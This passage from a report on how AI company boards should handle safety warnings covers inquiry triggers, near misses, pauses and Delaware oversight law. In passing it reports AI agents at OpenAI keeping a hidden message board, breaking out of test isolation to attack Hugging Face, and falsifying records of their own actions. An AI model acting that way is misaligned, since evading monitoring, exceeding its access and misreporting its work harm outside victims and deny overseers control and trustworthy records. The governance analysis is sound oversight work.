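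No board will know these numbers precisely, and directors who dread an inquiry can choose figures that make one look wasteful. Ranges are harder to manipulate than single figures. If the loss could be from $50 million to $1 billion, the threshold lies between 1% and 20%, and the complaint warrants an inquiry at either end. The resignation warrants one only if the loss would be large, so directors should ask what the person who resigned worked on before they argue about probabilities.

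### Cheap checks first

Directors can often learn a lot for far less than the $5 million an inquiry would cost. Suppose a researcher has resigned, and the board puts the chance of a hidden safety failure at 10%. For $20,000, an independent engineer can compare the original test logs with the published safety report. The two conflict at 80% of laboratories with a hidden failure and, because of innocent mistakes, at 10% of the others. A conflict would raise the chance of a failure to about 47%, and a match would lower it to about 2%. If the board holds an inquiry whenever that chance is above 20%, it would hold one after a conflict but not after a match.

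A check is wasteful if no result could change the decision. In a medical example from the National Academies, the chance of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would skip the test because they would treat the patient either way. Asking the chief executive whether everything is all right is of little use for a similar reason. Managers at nearly every laboratory, sound or failing, would say yes, so the answer would barely change the board's estimate of the risk.

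The compliance officer's complaint differs from the resignation. Even if the logs matched the report, the chance of a failure would still be 19%, just under the threshold, and the difference is well within any reasonable margin of error. The board might as well begin the inquiry and check the logs first.

Directors should sometimes act on a warning before they have investigated it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat at once, because testing would only add risk. Between them, the doctor should test and let the result decide. For a board, treating at once means pausing a release or shutting down a test. Unlike the doctor, the board must still investigate afterwards,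 because it can't repair a safeguard without knowing how it failed.

### Getting used to warnings

All of this assumes that people recognise a warning when they see one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept a fault it has survived many times. Vaughan worked on the official investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and her *System Effects* compares that loss with the loss of Challenger in 1986. Seals called O-rings had been eroding for years before Challenger was lost, and insulating foam had been breaking off shuttles long before a piece fatally damaged Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam may have come off on every mission.

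Vaughan found that the engineers had reasons for carrying on. After a flight with damage, the next would have little or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the fault. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, and others became so common that they looked like normal operation. Nobody hid the problems, and the whole agency knew about them. But NASA's leaders relied on project teams to tell them how serious the problems were, and the formal review before each launch passed those teams' conclusions upward. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". A board that reads only management's summary of a risk is in the same position. Boeing's directors were in that position when they read each year that managers were working on false stamping.

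Safe flights are some evidence of safety, but much less than they seem. Suppose engineers think a fault is equally likely to be harmless or to destroy one flight in 50. After 24 safe flights, the number of shuttle launches before Challenger's last, the chance that the fault is destructive has fallen only from 50% to about 38%.

Experiments suggest that people may not treat a near miss as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The lucky manager scored about as well as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options because they felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds. Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin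 found this effect when people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015).

Even airlines, which are unusually good at studying near misses, don't learn from all of them. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes research by Peter Madsen and colleagues on data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses that fit a recognised category that had already caused accidents, but they were liable to miss the lessons of other near misses. The agents' message board that OpenAI's responders found in June 2026 did not fit such a category either.

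Recorded near misses can also accumulate without anyone having to act on the total. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had data on repeated close encounters and had not acted on the concerns of its local controllers (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). In its final report (2026), the NTSB counted 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet on two helicopter routes between January 2018 and February 2025, including 348 within 500 feet. FAA rules required a yearly review of such routes, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone was doing these reviews there.

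Directors have some influence over whether staff recognise near misses. Madsen co-wrote another study of NASA, which used two decades of records from unmanned missions. Design World reports that it found staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. A board that regularly asks what would have happened with worse luck at least signals that it takes safety seriously.

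### The argument over low triggers

An inquiry trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges the board or a committee to start asking questions. The main argument for setting triggers well below the legal standard is that a judge punishes only conscious disregard, whereas a board is trying to prevent the harm. Asking too early wastes some time and money, but by the time a legal red flag appears it may be too late to prevent the harm, as it was with the Hugging Face break-in.

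Cost is a good argument against opening full inquiries on weak evidence. If a board opened one after every public resignation in the example, it would hold about ten inquiries for each failure it found, and would spend roughly $50 million to save an average of $25 million. Cost is not a good argument against a trigger that requires only one email from a director and an afternoon of a manager's time.

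Another objection is alarm fatigue, the tendency of people who hear too many alarms to stop responding to them. Most of the evidence comes from intensive care. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research finding that 86% to 99.5% of alarms are false and that nurses face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignore alarms or switch them off, and American regulators have linked the problem to deaths.

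The figures vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which devices had properly triggered only 16.9%. Even an accurate alarm can require no action, for instance when a patient's oxygen dips and recovers within seconds. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* puts the share of alarms that do require action below 23%. Like the oxygen alarm, many yellow flags are accurate but concern something already under control.

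This evidence applies better to a laboratory's security staff than to its directors. A committee that gets five warnings a quarter faces far fewer than a nurse does. But it could still start to disregard them if four of the five were always trivial, so someone has to sort the warnings before the committee sees them.

Hospitals have tried using fixed rules to decide which events need an inquiry. The Veterans Affairs health system scores each event by how severe the harm was or could have been and how likely the event is to happen again. Under its rule, staff examine the causes of a close call if it could have been catastrophic, even when a repeat is unlikely. PSQH's *Report from NPSF Revitalizes Root Cause Analysis* notes that one person can apply such a score without convening a committee. In a study of 104 Veterans Affairs cases that AHRQ PSNet summarises, such a scoring rule selected nearly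 57% for a full analysis. Existing practice selected 17% and left out 45 events that the rule rated as potentially frequent and very harmful.

So a low trigger more than tripled the work, and the study's summary includes no finding that the extra reviews would have prevented any injuries. To manage the workload, the health-care institute IHI advises hospitals in *RCA2 FAQs* (2023) to start with the events that did the most actual harm, work down as resources allow, and review common close calls in groups. An AI company could group minor sandbox escapes in the same way, giving directors one analysis of 30 events instead of 30 reports.

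Lawyers raise the third objection, that a log of triggers would give shareholders who request board records a dated list of what the directors knew. Written triggers would also create a rule that the directors could break, and if they held no inquiry when the rule required one, their inaction would look deliberate.

That risk is real, but much of it exists even without a log. The complaint that hurt the directors of Regions would still have existed, and Boeing's records helped its directors because they showed managers responding. A log is good evidence of effort if every question in it has a specific answer, but it is dangerous if answers are left blank. A board should therefore adopt only triggers it intends to act on, which is easier when most of them only require asking a question.

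Keeping no records is also risky, because a company that decided case by case and kept no notes would struggle to answer federal prosecutors' questions about how it handles warnings. Prosecutors consider how well a company's compliance programme worked when they decide whether to charge it, according to the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). JD Supra quotes questions from this guidance, including how a company decides which complaints or red flags merit further investigation and what it does to document investigations properly.

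On balance, the threshold for asking a question should be very low and the threshold for a full inquiry much higher, though still below the point at which a court would find bad faith.

### A one-page trigger list

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual *IMC 0309* (2023) lists fixed criteria for deciding whether an event calls for a special inspection, a larger "augmented" team or a full incident investigation team. Staff can use the criteria alone or with an estimate of the risk. Fixed criteria also suit a board, because directors can agree that a safeguard has failed twice much faster than they can agree on whether a risk is 15% or 25%.

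The list below applies the same idea to an AI developer. Incident severity levels determine how quickly directors hear about an incident, and directors then use this list to decide what to do about it.

| Step | Any one of these conditions starts it | Who can pull the trigger | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask management | The company misses a safety commitment, or weakens a safety rule within 60 days of a release. Someone leaves a senior safety job. A complaint, subpoena or lawsuit points to a fact that the company can check. A near miss fits no known category. | Any director | Managers answer in writing within seven days and attach the original records. |
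| Committee review | The records contradict what managers told the board or the public. Two independent sources describe the same failure. The same safeguard fails twice in 90 days. A model acts on an outside system without permission. Managers miss the seven-day deadline. | The committee's chair, or any two directors | The committee meets within 14 days and questions the staff involved without their managers present. |
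| Full inquiry | Someone with direct knowledge alleges in detail that the company is breaking a safety law or hiding a failed test. A regulator finds a violation. A model seriously harms people outside the company. A senior manager appears to have misled the board. | The committee's chair. Only a majority of the committee can stop it, within 48 hours. | Directors decide at once whether to pause any work, then open the inquiry. |

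Seven days is a tight deadline compared with the 28 days the median organisation in NAVEX's data took to close a case, but managers only have to hand over records in that time. If they can't find the log of a required safety test, the committee should hear about it.

The condition about independent sources guards against the double counting in the example. Before relying on this condition, the chair should ask each person how they know what they reported. If both heard the story from the same engineer, the board has only one source, and the chair should talk to that engineer.

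A director who is also a manager can invoke a trigger but should have no vote on stopping an inquiry. At Anthropic, the board would first have to decide which directors make up the committee, since its safety policy names none. At OpenAI, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could keep the list of triggers, but the chair should tell the operating company's board whenever someone invokes one, so that each board knows what the other is asking.

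Stopping a full inquiry takes a vote and a written explanation, which makes holding one the default. The NRC's staff manual has long included forms for this purpose, and its 2011 version lists one for decisions that rest on fixed criteria alone and another for those that also use a risk estimate. A board's record of a decision not to inquire can fit on a page:

- the warning, the date it arrived and the condition it met
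- the records that directors checked, and who supplied them
- the reason for not going further, including a rough estimate of the chance of a failure and the possible harm
- how each director voted, with any dissent in the director's own words
- what new fact would reopen the question, and the date on which the committee will look at it again

Nobody whose bonus or product depends on the answer should write this page. Directors should give "management is addressing it" as the reason only if they can also state what managers have finished and how someone checked it.

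Once a year, the committee should compare these pages with what came to light later. It should expect most questions to reveal no failure. If each of 20 warnings had a 10% chance of reflecting a real failure, the board would find two on average, and about one time in eight it would find none. A year without discoveries is therefore a weak reason to raise the triggers. If the committee considered a failure and dismissed it, however, it has a strong reason to reread its explanation.

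## Running the inquiry and acting on what it finds

A board that opens an inquiry has to protect the evidence, decide whether any work should stop, choose investigators and act on what they report. Delaware courts give directors a lot of freedom in how they do this. The practical problems are harder, because a deleted log or a poorly chosen scope can keep even a legally adequate inquiry from establishing what happened.

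### The first three days

The committee's chair should first make sure every director who will vote has read the warning itself, not just a manager's summary. A short covering note should list what the company knows, what it doesn't know and who is finding out.

Management doesn't need a full explanation of a problem before telling the board. In September 2018, investigators found malicious software in a guest database that Marriott had acquired when it bought Starwood, a rival hotel chain. According to Will (2021), in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, staff told the chief executive the same day, and he told the board the next day. Marriott didn't learn until two months later that hackers had reached guests' personal information. The breach affected up to 500 million people.

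The company must also preserve evidence. Besides emails, engineers should save the exact version of the model, the prompts it received, its reasoning and actions, the monitoring alerts, and staff messages about whether to continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's engineers accidentally wiped the agents' message board when they rebuilt a crashed service. METR later found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions, so the company should store the copies where neither the managers under examination nor its AI agents can change them.

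The chair should limit how many people know who raised the alarm and forbid managers from trying to find out. During the inquiry, nobody should dismiss or reassign that person without the committee's approval. This rule will sometimes delay a justified dismissal, but only briefly, and the committee can still approve an urgent case after reading the evidence.

Investigators should interview the source within days and before the company agrees to any settlement. Weinstein and colleagues recount that Regions settled with its former lawyer within two weeks of receiving his complaint. A settlement can end a former employee's claim for money without establishing whether the accusation was true. Its terms should let the person keep talking to the board and regulators.

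### Deciding what to pause

The directors must then decide whether the company should stop anything during the inquiry. Pausing a launch may do nothing about the danger. For example, OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so only stopping the test would have helped.

| What to pause | A good reason | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| A release | A required safety test failed, or nobody can find its results. | Staff use the model inside the company. |
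| An evaluation | Agents got around isolation or monitoring. | Other tests run on the same systems. |
| A training run | The company can't secure the new model's weights, or training is teaching the model to cheat. | Staff and customers use existing models. |
| All use of one model | The model acted on outside systems, and nobody knows how. | Similar models may have the same fault. |

Directors can compare the cost of a pause with the harm it might prevent. Suppose stopping a test for a week costs $2 million, and continuing has a 1% chance of letting agents escape and do $500 million of damage. The expected loss from continuing is $5 million, so the pause is worthwhile even though the test would probably have ended safely.

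A board can act before it finishes investigating. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026) upheld the suspension and later dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, chief executive of Market Basket, a family-owned New England supermarket chain. In 2014, after an earlier board fired him, a walkout and customer boycott, which the judge found Demoulas had led, closed the stores and nearly bankrupted the company. In spring 2025, three outside directors heard rumours that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They suspended him on full pay while a law firm investigated.

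Demoulas objected that the directors had relied on hearsay and should have investigated first. Laster answered that the rules of evidence do not apply to business decisions, and that directors may judge how much information to collect before acting. The law firm interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees. It concluded that Demoulas had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for a walkout if the board dismissed him. The board dismissed him a week after receiving the report.

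The judge was deciding whether the directors had acted in good faith, and Demoulas had to prove that they had not. The decision therefore doesn't show that suspending him was wise. But it should reassure directors who fear that they need proof before stopping a risky test. Mondaq summarises the ruling as allowing boards to act on a credible risk without waiting for harm. A pause is also easier to reverse than a dismissal, so it needs less evidence.

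### What Anthropic's delay achieved

Anthropic has paused training after incidents and also when there had been no incident. In the summer of 2026 it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

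On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the delay was mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted it, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

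Estimates of the effect differ widely. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

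The two claims are compatible. Amodei was describing what Anthropic risks in a race with its competitors, while the forecasters were estimating how much time the delay gains. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, which may be one reason six weeks without pretraining gains so little time. If the forecasters are roughly right, most of the benefit has to come from the security and alignment work that staff complete in those weeks.

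A board should therefore let a pause end only when the work is finished. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which partly meets this standard. A stricter condition would name the result that counts as progress, such as an outside team failing to steal the weights in a two-week attempt. If directors write that condition down before the pause begins, managers will find it harder to argue later that whatever they have achieved is enough.

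### Choosing who runs the inquiry

Directors should control the inquiry, but few of them could read an agent's logs or conduct a legally sound interview. Most serious inquiries therefore need a committee, lawyers and engineers.

| Who | What they do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing safety committee | It can start the same day and knows the company's systems. | Its own past decisions may be part of the problem. |
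| Special committee | The board can choose members with no part in the events. | New members need time to learn the subject. |
| Outside law firm | It can interview staff, assess legal duties and protect confidential advice. | It may miss technical faults, and it may want more work from management. |
| Technical experts | They can reconstruct what a model did and repeat the test. | They usually depend on the company for data and access. |

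Delaware law lets the board of a company formed since July 1996 give most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The Market Basket directors formed an executive committee of three and left out William Shea, an ally of the chief executive, because they expected him to pass information on. Laster held that a board may exclude a director over such a concern if it has a rational basis for the concern, even if the concern turns out to be wrong. But he warned that a director who is shut out for a long time while a committee does the whole board's work might have a good claim of unfair treatment.

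A chief executive who sits on an AI company's board should take no part in an inquiry into his or her own conduct, except to answer questions. The same applies to a director who approved the disputed release or manages the team under investigation. The board should record why it is excluding someone and review the reason each month.

Independence from the chief executive also depends on who hires and pays the investigators. If the general counsel reports to the chief executive and picks a law firm that earns millions from the company each year, the firm has a reason to soften its findings. The committee should choose the firm, sign its contract and receive its drafts first. Managers can ask for factual errors in a draft to be corrected, but should do so in writing so the committee can see every change they asked for.

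Market Basket's board did this less well. The law firm Quinn Emanuel advised the three directors on their dispute with Demoulas, investigated him and then represented them against him in court. This did not hurt the directors, since Demoulas never disputed the report's conclusions. But a chief executive who did dispute such a report could fairly say that his opponents' lawyers had written it. An AI company would do better to use separate firms for the investigation and any lawsuit.

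### Access and legal privilege

The investigators' contract should state what they can access. For a safety incident, that means the original logs and prompts, the model itself, records of earlier incidents involving the same safeguard, and interviews with staff without their managers present. Engineers may need to run the model again, because a transcript shows what the model did once but not how often it would do the same thing. The investigators should also be free to follow leads outside the inquiry's original dates. If managers refuse access to something, the committee's chair should settle the dispute within a day or two.

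Staff may discuss company business on personal devices, so investigators should ask about those too. At Market Basket, Demoulas and two suspended deputies used temporary phones to stay in touch. In the lawsuit that followed, Demoulas at first disclosed only his usual phone.

Involving lawyers can make an inquiry's findings harder to publish. Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court when their purpose is legal advice, which encourages employees and lawyers to speak frankly. The underlying facts are not privileged, so a safety log doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer has read it. But a lawyer's memo about the log may be, and if the company publishes part of the memo, its opponents may argue that it has given up the right to withhold the rest. Companies therefore tend to publish a short summary or nothing.

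Secrecy can also hurt the directors. In the Regions case, the bank redacted its board records so heavily that the judge could not tell what its outside lawyers had advised. Weinstein and colleagues advise boards to avoid excessive redaction when they give records to shareholders.

A board can deal with this at the start by having engineers write a factual report for publication and lawyers write the committee separate advice on liability. But regulators and plaintiffs can use the published report against the company, as California has used OpenAI's admissions in its suit. A company that cares only about winning lawsuits may therefore prefer not to publish. The case for publishing is stronger for a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the people its models could harm.

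### Altman's dismissal and the review that followed

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Helen Toner, one of the three, testified during the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director, came to her with serious concerns about Altman. According to courtroom reporting by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she said a "pattern of behavior", including problems with "honesty and candor", led to the dismissal, rather than any single act. Toner also said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the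 board being poorly informed.

A pattern is hard to prove because each incident may have an innocent explanation. Directors need to collect the incidents, check them against documents and hear the other side. At the trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the governance expert David Schizer, asked to assume this was true, said a board cannot accept such conduct. In 2023, a director could easily have checked the allegation by asking for the review and, if there wasn't one, asking the company's lawyers whether they had said it was unnecessary.

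The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). That verdict does not settle whether Altman was honest with his directors. According to some testimony, the board's dismissal of Altman failed because the board got bad legal advice, but experts quoted in Atkins (2026), *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

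After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not a full report. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns.

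WilmerHale was asked about Altman's dismissal, but not about whether managers were giving directors false information about safety reviews, which is the question that matters most for safety. That could have happened even if safety concerns didn't cause the dismissal, and the published summary doesn't address it. The review also came too late to inform the decision about Altman's job, because the company had already reinstated him.

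OpenAI's old board made the mistake of dismissing Altman at once, with no findings to show employees who demanded an explanation. Market Basket's directors also acted suddenly and kept their plans from their chief executive, Demoulas. But they suspended him first, prepared for a public fight and had a 36-page report in hand before they dismissed him. They had the support of shareholders with a majority of the votes.

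A suspension might have failed at OpenAI too, because Altman was popular with staff and investors wanted him back. A longer secret inquiry could have leaked, giving him time to organise support. But if an independent investigator had reported specific false statements, employees would have had evidence to weigh against their loyalty to him.

### Who examined the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI investigated the July 2026 attack with outside advisers and, it told Fortune, oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, but only from July 7 to July 13, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

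Within those dates, the outside researchers had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR called this "an excellent precedent". The researchers published a 91-page analysis on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. The narrow scope probably helped them finish so quickly.

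But the period the outsiders could examine began only when testing resumed, after staff had twice noticed the agents' message board, and ended before the week in which OpenAI failed to realise that its own agents were responsible. METR and Redwood could explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but they had no remit to judge whether people at OpenAI should have stopped them.

OpenAI's own 37-page report covered the earlier and later periods, but it did not name the people who made the decisions or identify when directors first heard. It also omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents. An outside engineer would want to read that prompt because its wording can affect how hard a model tries to get around an obstacle. The full record might show that the prompt was harmless, but OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about it.

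The Safety and Security Committee also had a conflict of interest, because a thorough review would ask whether managers told it about the early warnings and, if so, what it did next. A second group, made up of directors outside the committee and a law firm they chose, could have examined how the warnings were handled while METR and Redwood studied the agents. It could have reported a month or two later without delaying the technical findings.

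### From findings to decisions

An inquiry's report should separate what happened from what it means and what the company should do about it. The findings should be specific, because a general one like "communication was inadequate" is hard to act on. If the evidence showed that the on-call responder learned of the message board on June 27 and told nobody outside the test team, the report should say so, and the company would have a better idea of what to fix.

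The committee should then accept or reject each finding, give a reason, and assign every accepted finding an owner and a deadline. After a hypothetical escape from a test environment, three of its decisions might look like this.

| Finding | Decision | Owner and deadline | Proof that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared software service. | Give each test its own isolated copy. | Head of security, before any test restarts | Outside testers fail to get out in five days. |
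| A manager told staff not to report the escape. | Remove the manager from incident decisions while the committee considers discipline. | Committee's chair, within 24 hours | Staff confirm that they report to someone else. |
| The published safety report stated that no escape had occurred. | Correct the report and take legal advice on notifying regulators. | General counsel, within seven days | A director compares the correction with the logs. |

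If the inquiry finds that the company is breaking the law, stopping the violation comes first. The Regions case shows the danger of waiting until the company finds a way to replace the income. A complicated repair may take months, but the company can often suspend the illegal activity in the meantime.

Courts are much more lenient with directors who try to fix a problem and fail. In February 2017, Marriott's directors heard that Starwood's systems lacked tokenization, which replaces sensitive data with meaningless symbols. The chief information officer told them that work on a fix would begin immediately. The full board received its next cybersecurity update a year later, and hackers had access to the guest database the whole time.

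Shareholders sued, and Will dismissed the case. She thought that, with hindsight, the plan had probably been too slow, but a failed attempt to fix a problem generally isn't bad faith. In her view, directors who try and fall short differ from directors who choose to do nothing in both "extent and intent". It also mattered that nobody had told the directors that Starwood's systems broke the law. The systems fell short of a security standard set by the card companies' contracts.

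Directors of a large AI developer should be careful about relying on Marriott. If an inquiry finds that the company dropped a safeguard its framework promises, that may already violate SB 53. Directors who know this and wait a year for an update would be in a weaker position than Marriott's directors. A year is also far too long to wait when a safeguard has failed. The committee could ask for evidence of progress after 30 days and again after 90, then have someone outside the responsible team repeat the original test at six months. A director should also ask the source then whether anyone has punished them for speaking up.

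### What the minutes should record

The board of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, hired lawyers but had almost nothing to show for it. The lawsuit concerned a subsidiary that filled syringes with cancer drugs, and was separate from the one over the company's opioid sales. Shareholders alleged that the subsidiary combined the small amounts left in used vials to make extra doses, worked in unclean conditions and skipped required sterility tests.

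Potter Anderson's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* lists the warnings. An outside report identified compliance failures in 2007, but the board's audit committee allegedly never received it. In 2010, a law firm's review found deficiencies, and a former chief operating officer of the division sued over the practices. Federal prosecutors later sent a subpoena. The directors signed an annual report that disclosed the subpoena, yet no minutes mentioned it, according to Troutman Pepper's *The Latest Successful Caremark Claim*.

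The syringe business stayed open until 2014. A subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $208 million fine and a $52 million forfeiture, according to BLB&G's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*. In 2020 the Court of Chancery let the shareholders' suit go ahead. Weinstein and colleagues note that the board had recorded neither what its lawyers found nor what it did in response. Even if the directors had discussed both at length, a judge at that stage could infer from the missing records that they had done nothing.

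The directors ultimately avoided liability. The board appointed a new, independent director as a one-person committee to decide whether the suit was worth pursuing, and he concluded that it was not. The court accepted his judgment and dismissed the suit in 2023, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal a year later, as Montgomery (2024) reported in *Del. Justices Uphold Toss Of AmerisourceBergen Syringe Suit*. By then the case had lasted nearly five years.

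Minutes have become more important since then, because amendments to Delaware's corporate statute have narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before suing. That makes suits harder to bring, but directors also rely more on their formal records to show what they did. A useful entry would state that the committee received the investigators' report on March 4, accepted five of its six findings, rejected the sixth because the logs contradicted it, and ordered testing to remain paused until outside engineers had checked the repair. It should also record each deadline and any director's dissent. An entry such as "Counsel gave an update on the sandbox matter, and discussion followed" would record none of this. The committee can keep detailed legal advice in a separate privileged paper.

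Someone independent of the chief executive should write these minutes. Market Basket's corporate secretary was Demoulas's personal lawyer, and she testified that she generally drafted minutes to protect management. The minutes from 2019 to August 2024 recorded no board requests for budgets or capital spending plans, although the judge, Laster, found that two directors had long been asking for more such information. The two directors had at first argued with the secretary over the wording of the minutes, then given up. Laster did not treat the minutes as decisive, but he had heard witnesses at a three-day trial, and a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss hears none.

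### Signs that an inquiry is failing

The committee's chair should check the inquiry's progress every week and step in if any of these happen:

- The scope begins after the first warning or stops before the decisions that managers made. The chair should extend the dates or start a second inquiry.
- Investigators have not interviewed the source after a week, or managers are choosing whom they may interview.
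- The chief executive sees drafts before the committee does, or conclusions change without new evidence.
- Records have disappeared and nobody can explain who deleted them.
- Staff restart the paused work because a date has arrived, although the repair hasn't passed its test.
- The deadline moves twice and no new facts explain why.
- The source, or someone who helped the investigators, loses a job or a project.
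- Directors hear the findings only in a spoken briefing and cannot keep a copy.
- The report blames "culture" or "process" and identifies no decision that anyone could have made differently.
- Six months later, managers describe a repair as "ongoing" and cannot show a single finished part.

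## What happens to a board that ignores a warning

Directors who ignore a clear warning rarely pay with their own money. Most suits over board oversight end early because a judge dismisses them or the company's insurers pay to settle. The Delaware Court of Chancery held its first trial of an oversight claim in February 2026, thirty years after the Caremark opinion.

### Asking for the company's records

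Suppose an AI developer's agents break into a hospital's network, and newspapers report that the board had heard about the flaw months before. A shareholder who wants to sue needs to know exactly what the directors heard. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* explains that shareholders can't use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, to gather those facts at this stage. Their main option is to demand the company's books and records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute.

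A shareholder's demand to inspect company records needs a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and some supporting evidence. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough et al., 2025) describes this burden of proof as the lowest in Delaware law. In July 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court revived an Amazon shareholder's demand based on unfinished lawsuits and investigations that had moved past untested allegations. Earlier that year, Vice Chancellor Laster accepted as evidence news articles that relied on anonymous sources. By those standards, an OpenAI shareholder could probably justify a demand about the Hugging Face attack from the public record alone.

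On March 25, 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to get useful records by limiting what they can normally see to formal documents, such as minutes, papers for board meetings and questionnaires about directors' independence. For many of these categories, shareholders can see only the last three years of records. Akerman (2025) lists companies' actual and threatened moves to states such as Texas and Nevada among the reasons for the change.

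The list does not include emails. A shareholder who wants them must now show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential. Previously, the shareholder only had to show a need on the balance of probabilities. If a company lacks proper minutes, a court can still order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

This matters a lot at an AI company, where the best evidence about an incident is often in staff messages. If a safety engineer emailed a director to say that managers had skipped a test, the email would show that the director knew. But the shareholder might see only a slide from the next board meeting listing testing as on schedule. The amended law also requires any later complaint to incorporate the documents the company produced, as Holmes and colleagues point out. The judge can then read the whole slide deck, including the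 reassuring pages that the shareholder left out.

In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the parts of the same law that protect certain deals involving conflicts of interest, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). The ruling did not concern the law's limits on records.

### Getting past the board

The shareholder must then show that asking the board to sue would be futile. On a board of seven, this requires showing that at least four directors could not judge the claim impartially. If three directors read a warning and agreed to suppress it, and the other four never heard of it, the suit could fail no matter how strong the evidence against the three. The shareholder would need to show that at least one of the other four was too close to the three to decide fairly.

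Courts generally consider the directors in office when the shareholder sues, so replacing half the board after a scandal makes it harder to sue. The new directors could bring the claim against their predecessors, but they may not want to.

The shareholder must also allege specific facts that support an inference of bad faith, and then prove bad faith at trial. William Allen, who wrote the Caremark opinion, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (Ervine 2026, *Duty of Oversight*). Even a shareholder who survives a motion to dismiss can lose control of the case, because the board may appoint a special committee of independent directors to take it over. AmerisourceBergen's committee used that power to end the suit over the company's syringe business.

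### Private companies, Texas and Nevada

The duty applies to private companies too. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes that Blue Bell was privately held. But at a private AI developer, the shareholders who can enforce the duty are mainly founders, staff and investors, who may not want to bring a suit that lowers the value of their own shares.

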